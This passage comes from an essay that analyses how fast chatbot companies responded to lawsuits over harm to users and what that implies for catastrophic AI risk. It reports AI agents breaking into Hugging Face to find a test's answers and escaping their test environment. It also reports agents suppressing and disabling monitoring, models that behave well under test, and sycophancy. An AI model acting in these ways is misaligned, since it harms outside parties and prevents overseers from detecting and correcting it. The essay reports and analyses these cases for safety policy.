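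The company did give up users and future customers. Its chief executive said that earlier protections had already driven away much of the under-18 audience and that he expected to lose more, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* notes that advertisers want to reach that generation. Still, the company was unprofitable and 10% of its users were under 18, so it had less to lose than Meta.

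Cost fits the order of the responses better than the other explanations do, but it doesn't account for the timing of Character.AI's ban. If the ban cost so little, the company could have introduced it thirteen months earlier.

### What the lawsuits caused

The dates show that a change followed a lawsuit, but they don't prove that the lawsuit caused it. Character.AI's one-day response is an example. *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection* (Anderson, 2024) reports the company's claim that it had invested heavily in safety over the previous six months. That work would have begun around April 2024, after Setzer's death but before his mother had found a lawyer, so the suit may have determined little more than the day of the announcement.

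The ban has too many possible causes to be attributed to any one of them. Between 11 September and 28 October 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry, the Senate held its hearing, OpenAI launched parental controls, California's governor signed SB 243, and two senators announced the GUARD Act. Two days after the hearing, Senator Hawley demanded documents on chatbot policies from Character.AI and four other companies, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). In October, reporters found that a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a reporter who had said she was a child. Character.AI announced the ban on 29 October, citing the press and regulators.

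The lawsuits helped produce several of these causes. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at the Senate hearing. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Bloomberg Government that more companies might verify ages in response to the government inquiries and public anger that the litigation had generated. If she is right, a suit can have a large effect even if no court rules on it.

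Meta's case is a rough test of how a company responds when it hasn't been sued for wrongful death. Meta was not a defendant in Garcia's case or the Raines', but the press had exposed its rules allowing "sensual" chats with children. Nolan reports that by October 2025 it had announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters. Bad publicity and the threat of regulation were apparently enough to make Meta announce a feature much like OpenAI's, though it could also see what was happening to the companies that families had sued.

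OpenAI's age prediction is harder to trace to a single cause. *Their teenage sons died by suicide*, from The Public's Radio, reports that a spokesperson told NPR in the week of the hearing that the company was working on it. That was three weeks after the Raines sued, so the suit, the hearing and an existing plan are all plausible reasons.

Companies also have a legal motive to act early that has little to do with how well a feature works. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) advises them that documented, repeated safety testing will put them in a much better position in court. A feature launched for that reason may still protect people, but how quickly it launched mostly shows how seriously the company takes the litigation.

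Matthew Bergman, who represents several of the families, called Character.AI's ban "the only time in 30 years of litigation" he had seen a company take responsibility in this way. He has an interest in showing that his suits get results, but he was also praising a company he was suing. His comparison suggests that the ban was unusual, whatever caused it.

### The harms with no response time

The tables include only cases where somebody noticed a harm, blamed a product and found a lawyer. Harms that nobody noticed have no response time, so they can't raise the average.

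Timings based on lawsuits leave out many reported harms. Around 250 people had contacted Jain's organisation about harms they attributed to chatbots, according to an estimate The Bureau of Investigative Journalism published in July 2026. By mid-October the group had filed about 16 lawsuits against OpenAI in California's state courts, by Bernard and Hendrix's count, or roughly one for every sixteen people. Many of the others may have had weak claims, or problems that a chatbot did not cause. Some described lost sleep or withdrawal from friends and family, which can be serious but rarely leads to a lawsuit and has no single date from which to start counting.

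Leaving out unfinished cases causes a similar bias. Suppose ten harms came to light five years ago and companies corrected three of them, after one, two and three years. The three corrected cases average two years, but the other seven harms are still uncorrected after five. In the chatbot cases, Character.AI's 14½ months is the only completed interval for compensation, so an average of completed intervals would leave out every family still waiting for compensation from OpenAI.

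Using tobacco as the baseline introduces another bias, because people remember tobacco for how long correction took. National Law Review groups the ChatGPT cases with tobacco, silica, asbestos and opioids, and each would give a different figure for how long correction normally takes. Social media is the fairer comparison, and the chatbot companies are ahead of it by a few years.

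## What the speed implies for other AI harms

The chatbot companies' lead over social media could be a reason for optimism about AI in general. The hopeful argument goes roughly like this:

1. People notice the harm an AI system does while it is still small.
2. Companies can change a model quickly, and they usually want to, because unsafe products lose customers and attract lawsuits.
3. When a company won't act, courts and legislatures make it act.
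4. So companies will correct dangerous behaviour before it grows into something worse.

The conclusion also depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose a correction takes 13 months, as Character.AI's ban did after Garcia sued. By then, a harm that doubles every two years would have grown to about one and a half times its original size, and one that doubles every two months to 90 times.

### Why correction might keep up

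The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt. They think market forces will in many cases give companies enough reason to prevent accidents, and that regulation should fill the gaps.

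"AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably, so a badly designed system should fail early, when its failures do little harm.

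Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the industry, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down. They think safety partly explains these outcomes. That is plausible, but they discuss only four companies. Also, a regulator could take Cruise's cars off the road, but no American regulator could have done the same to Character.AI, because chatbots don't need a licence.

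The journalist Derek Thompson sums up their historical claim as an "early period of safety chaos" before regulation catches up. Meatpacking, mining and aviation fit that description, as does tobacco, where regulation took a long time to catch up.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, where regulators were slower to act, partly because it is so hard to attribute a harm to the product. They therefore don't predict that every AI harm will be corrected quickly.

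In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a still more conditional position. They describe existing institutions as a source of stability that also needs "serious reforms". They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could leave less time to respond to each new problem. Their argument supports improving institutions, but it gives little support to the view that existing ones will be fast enough.

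### Why some failures might allow no correction

An AI harm can be corrected after it injures someone only if survivors can complain, they can identify the cause, and the company can still withdraw the product. All three conditions held in the chatbot cases. Writers on catastrophic AI risk worry about failures in which at least one would not hold.

*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines the most extreme case. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers intend. The first critical try comes when AI systems first have the power to kill or disempower all humans. If they use it, nobody will be in a position to sue or release an update. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* takes a more pessimistic view of the same idea. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that alignment would be impossible with a century and unlimited retries, but he expects people to have neither.

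Carlsmith separates the need to succeed the first time from the claim that people can't learn enough beforehand. Engineers get one chance to land a particular spacecraft on Mars, but they can test its parachute on Earth many times. Similarly, the argument for AI catastrophe needs a reason why earlier tests would mislead people.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives two such reasons. In the first scenario, companies and governments use AI to pursue whatever they can measure and gradually lose what they actually care about, though every measurement may look good along the way. In the second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence and eventually cause a sudden breakdown. Such a system could have a reason to behave well during tests. Neither scenario requires a malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise.

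Christiano also doubts that people could always withdraw a dangerous system. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he imagines a world that has delegated most of its work to AI. He says that rolling back the change would be impossible, partly because almost everyone doing that work, including the AI systems, would oppose it. The user protests over OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o were a small example of such opposition. OpenAI brought the model back after the protests, although it eventually retired it.

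Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative". They mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could help settle the question. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect it. Their definition is fair, but it leaves open that the risk is large, and the chatbot cases don't show whether it is. GPT-4o did nothing to hide its sycophancy or prevent its retirement, so OpenAI's ability to withdraw it is weak evidence about whether a developer could withdraw a system that tried to do either.

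### Three kinds of harm

The two arguments conflict less when applied to particular harms. The table shows, for each harm, which of the conditions that sped up the response to chatbot harms would probably hold.

| Condition | Sudden injury to a user | Slow harm to many users | Irreversible harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A victim who can connect the harm to the product | Usually | Rarely | Sometimes, but perhaps too late |
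| Records that show the cause | Usually, in the user's account | Mostly in data held by the company | In company logs, if monitoring worked |
| A legal claim that lawyers know how to bring | Yes | Mainly for states | For smaller incidents |
| A cheap change that would help | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| A product the company can withdraw | Yes, unless users can download it | Yes, though users may object | Perhaps, but this wouldn't undo the harm |

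The hopeful argument works best for sudden injuries to users. Suppose a chatbot gives a man the wrong dose of a medicine and he ends up in hospital. He has a record of the conversation, his doctors have the test results, and his lawyer knows which company to sue. The company can reproduce the mistake and update the model for everyone. It seems likely to respond within months, at least if the fix doesn't cost much.

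The main exception is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI can withdraw a bad ChatGPT update because ChatGPT runs on computers the company controls, but a developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model from other people's machines. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so this exception may cover many capable systems.

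Slow harm is much harder to correct, even when it is larger in total. If a chatbot raised the share of its 100 million users who become depressed from 10% to 10.5%, 500,000 more people would have depression. But 10.5 million users would be depressed altogether, so the chance that the chatbot caused any one person's depression would be only about 5%. Courts usually ask whether the product more likely than not caused the injury, so every one of those users could lose even though the company had harmed 500,000 of them.

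A state would have an easier case because it can use statistics about the whole group, as Mississippi did with smokers, but it would still need those statistics. To detect this effect reliably, a company could give a new feature to about 60,000 randomly chosen users, withhold it from another 60,000, and ask both groups about their mental health some months later. The groups Chai used to test its engagement rewards would have been too small to detect it. Companies already run experiments to find out whether a feature is popular, but they have less reason to run one that could produce evidence against them.

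This resembles Christiano's first scenario on a small scale. Time spent and thumbs-up ratings are easy to count, while loneliness and dependence develop slowly and have many causes. The fix may be expensive if the harm comes from the same quality that keeps people using the product. A company could also improve the number regulators watch without helping anyone, as cigarette makers did with "light" brands. For slow harms, the years social media has taken are a better guide than Character.AI's 13 months. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the follow-up to their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks too.

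### The attack on Hugging Face

The chatbot cases include no close precedent for irreversible harm to outsiders, but an incident in July 2026 gives some idea of how a response might go. OpenAI was testing experimental models as agents, software that carries out tasks with little human direction. According to the state complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had apparently been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

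OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. On 26 August it published a report and said it was tightening its monitoring, isolation of test systems and limits on internet access. California served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, 118 days after the announcement. The Raines took slightly longer to sue after their son's death.

California also did not need an injured ChatGPT user to sue. It sued under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI said the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

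So harm to outsiders can come to light, and a company and a state can respond within months. But 118 days is 47 times as long as the attack lasted. That delay was tolerable because the damage was limited and Hugging Face was still able to investigate. If the agents had shut down a hospital or destroyed something irreplaceable, the same response would have come too late to help the victims.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A less capable victim might not have noticed the attack or known whom to call. The state also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Some of the undisclosed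 incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders have no way to judge them.

A company also can't always rely on its own records. Boone writes that, according to the state's suit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This shows that a system can interfere with the evidence its developer would need to correct it, though not that the agents had a long-term plan to deceive anyone. By contrast, Zane Shamblin's and Adam Raine's conversations with GPT-4o stayed on record whatever the model wrote.

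The incident is also awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI's risks come much more from deployment than from development. These agents attacked another company during development, in a test meant to reveal dangerous abilities safely. In Narayanan and Kapoor's robot example, failures at this stage were supposed to do little harm. This failure did fairly little, but an outside company suffered part of it.

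Lawsuits also deter a company only up to the amount it can pay. Character Technologies is already bankrupt, and a disaster could cost far more than even OpenAI owns. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point, writing that it is "little consolation" that a careless company will eventually go out of business if it might take civilisation down with it.

### Acting before an injury

Both sides want protection against irreversible harm in place beforehand, but they disagree about where to put it. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer to strengthen the likely targets, for example by finding and fixing weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids, and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These defences help no matter which model an attacker uses. Restricting access to powerful models relies on a single barrier that cheaper training or an open-weight release could break.

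They concede two points that weaken their optimism. An attacker doesn't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI, so the decades of gradual change they expect elsewhere offer no protection here. They also concede that governments have done little to build resilience so far, and blame this partly on the difficulty of getting many agencies and legislators to act together. Thompson, whom they are replying to, thinks AI is unusual enough to justify extraordinary government restrictions.

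Kapoor and Narayanan give three signs that a restriction is extraordinary: it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. These are sensible objections to a broad ban on releasing models, where the danger comes from other people's misuse, but they are much weaker against rules for a company's own experiments. California is asking an ordinary court to restrain the company whose agents already carried out the attack. A rule requiring secure testing before another attack happens would be more precautionary, but it would still burden the company creating the risk.

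### Whether small failures give enough warning

An optimist can reply that catastrophes rarely come without smaller failures first. Several people who take catastrophic risk seriously at least partly agree. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, a LessWrong post that emphasises how little room there may be for error, quotes some of them. Carlsmith writes that people "still get to learn from non-existential failures". Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods.

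The chatbot cases partly support this. The April 2025 update was a limited failure, and public anger over it led OpenAI to promise sycophancy tests before future releases. The Hugging Face attack may lead to similar promises about the security of AI tests.

But a warning helps only if someone acts on it. California alleges in its complaint that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other companies' resources. If that is true, smaller failures did come first but didn't prevent the larger one. Some warnings also come too late to guide the next product. OpenAI released at least four newer models while the Raines waited for a trial.

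Companies may also fix a symptom without changing the incentive behind it. Chai's hotline message, for example, came with no reported change to how its chatbots chose their replies. With more capable systems, this kind of repair could make matters worse. If developers penalise a model for every lie they catch, it may learn either to stop lying or to tell only the lies they miss, and the test that prompted the repair can't distinguish between the two. A model that is better at detecting what its tests measure will also fail them less often, so fewer incidents could mean that the model is safer or only that it is harder to catch.

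This is a reason to doubt some corrections, but it doesn't make warnings useless. Outside researchers can test a repaired model in situations the developer did not train it for. After a company adds a hotline message, researchers could check whether the chatbot still agrees with a frightened user who never mentions suicide. If the company publishes an account like the one OpenAI gave of its April 2025 update, they can also look at what the company rewards in training.

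The changes OpenAI announced after the Hugging Face attack are mostly containment measures, such as stronger isolation and closer monitoring. These are worth having whatever caused the agents' behaviour, and they could prevent a repeat, but they would not remove whatever in the agents' training led them to break into another company to do well on a test. To find out whether that had changed, OpenAI would have to give the retrained models a new test where they could score higher by cheating, and let outsiders see how often they did.
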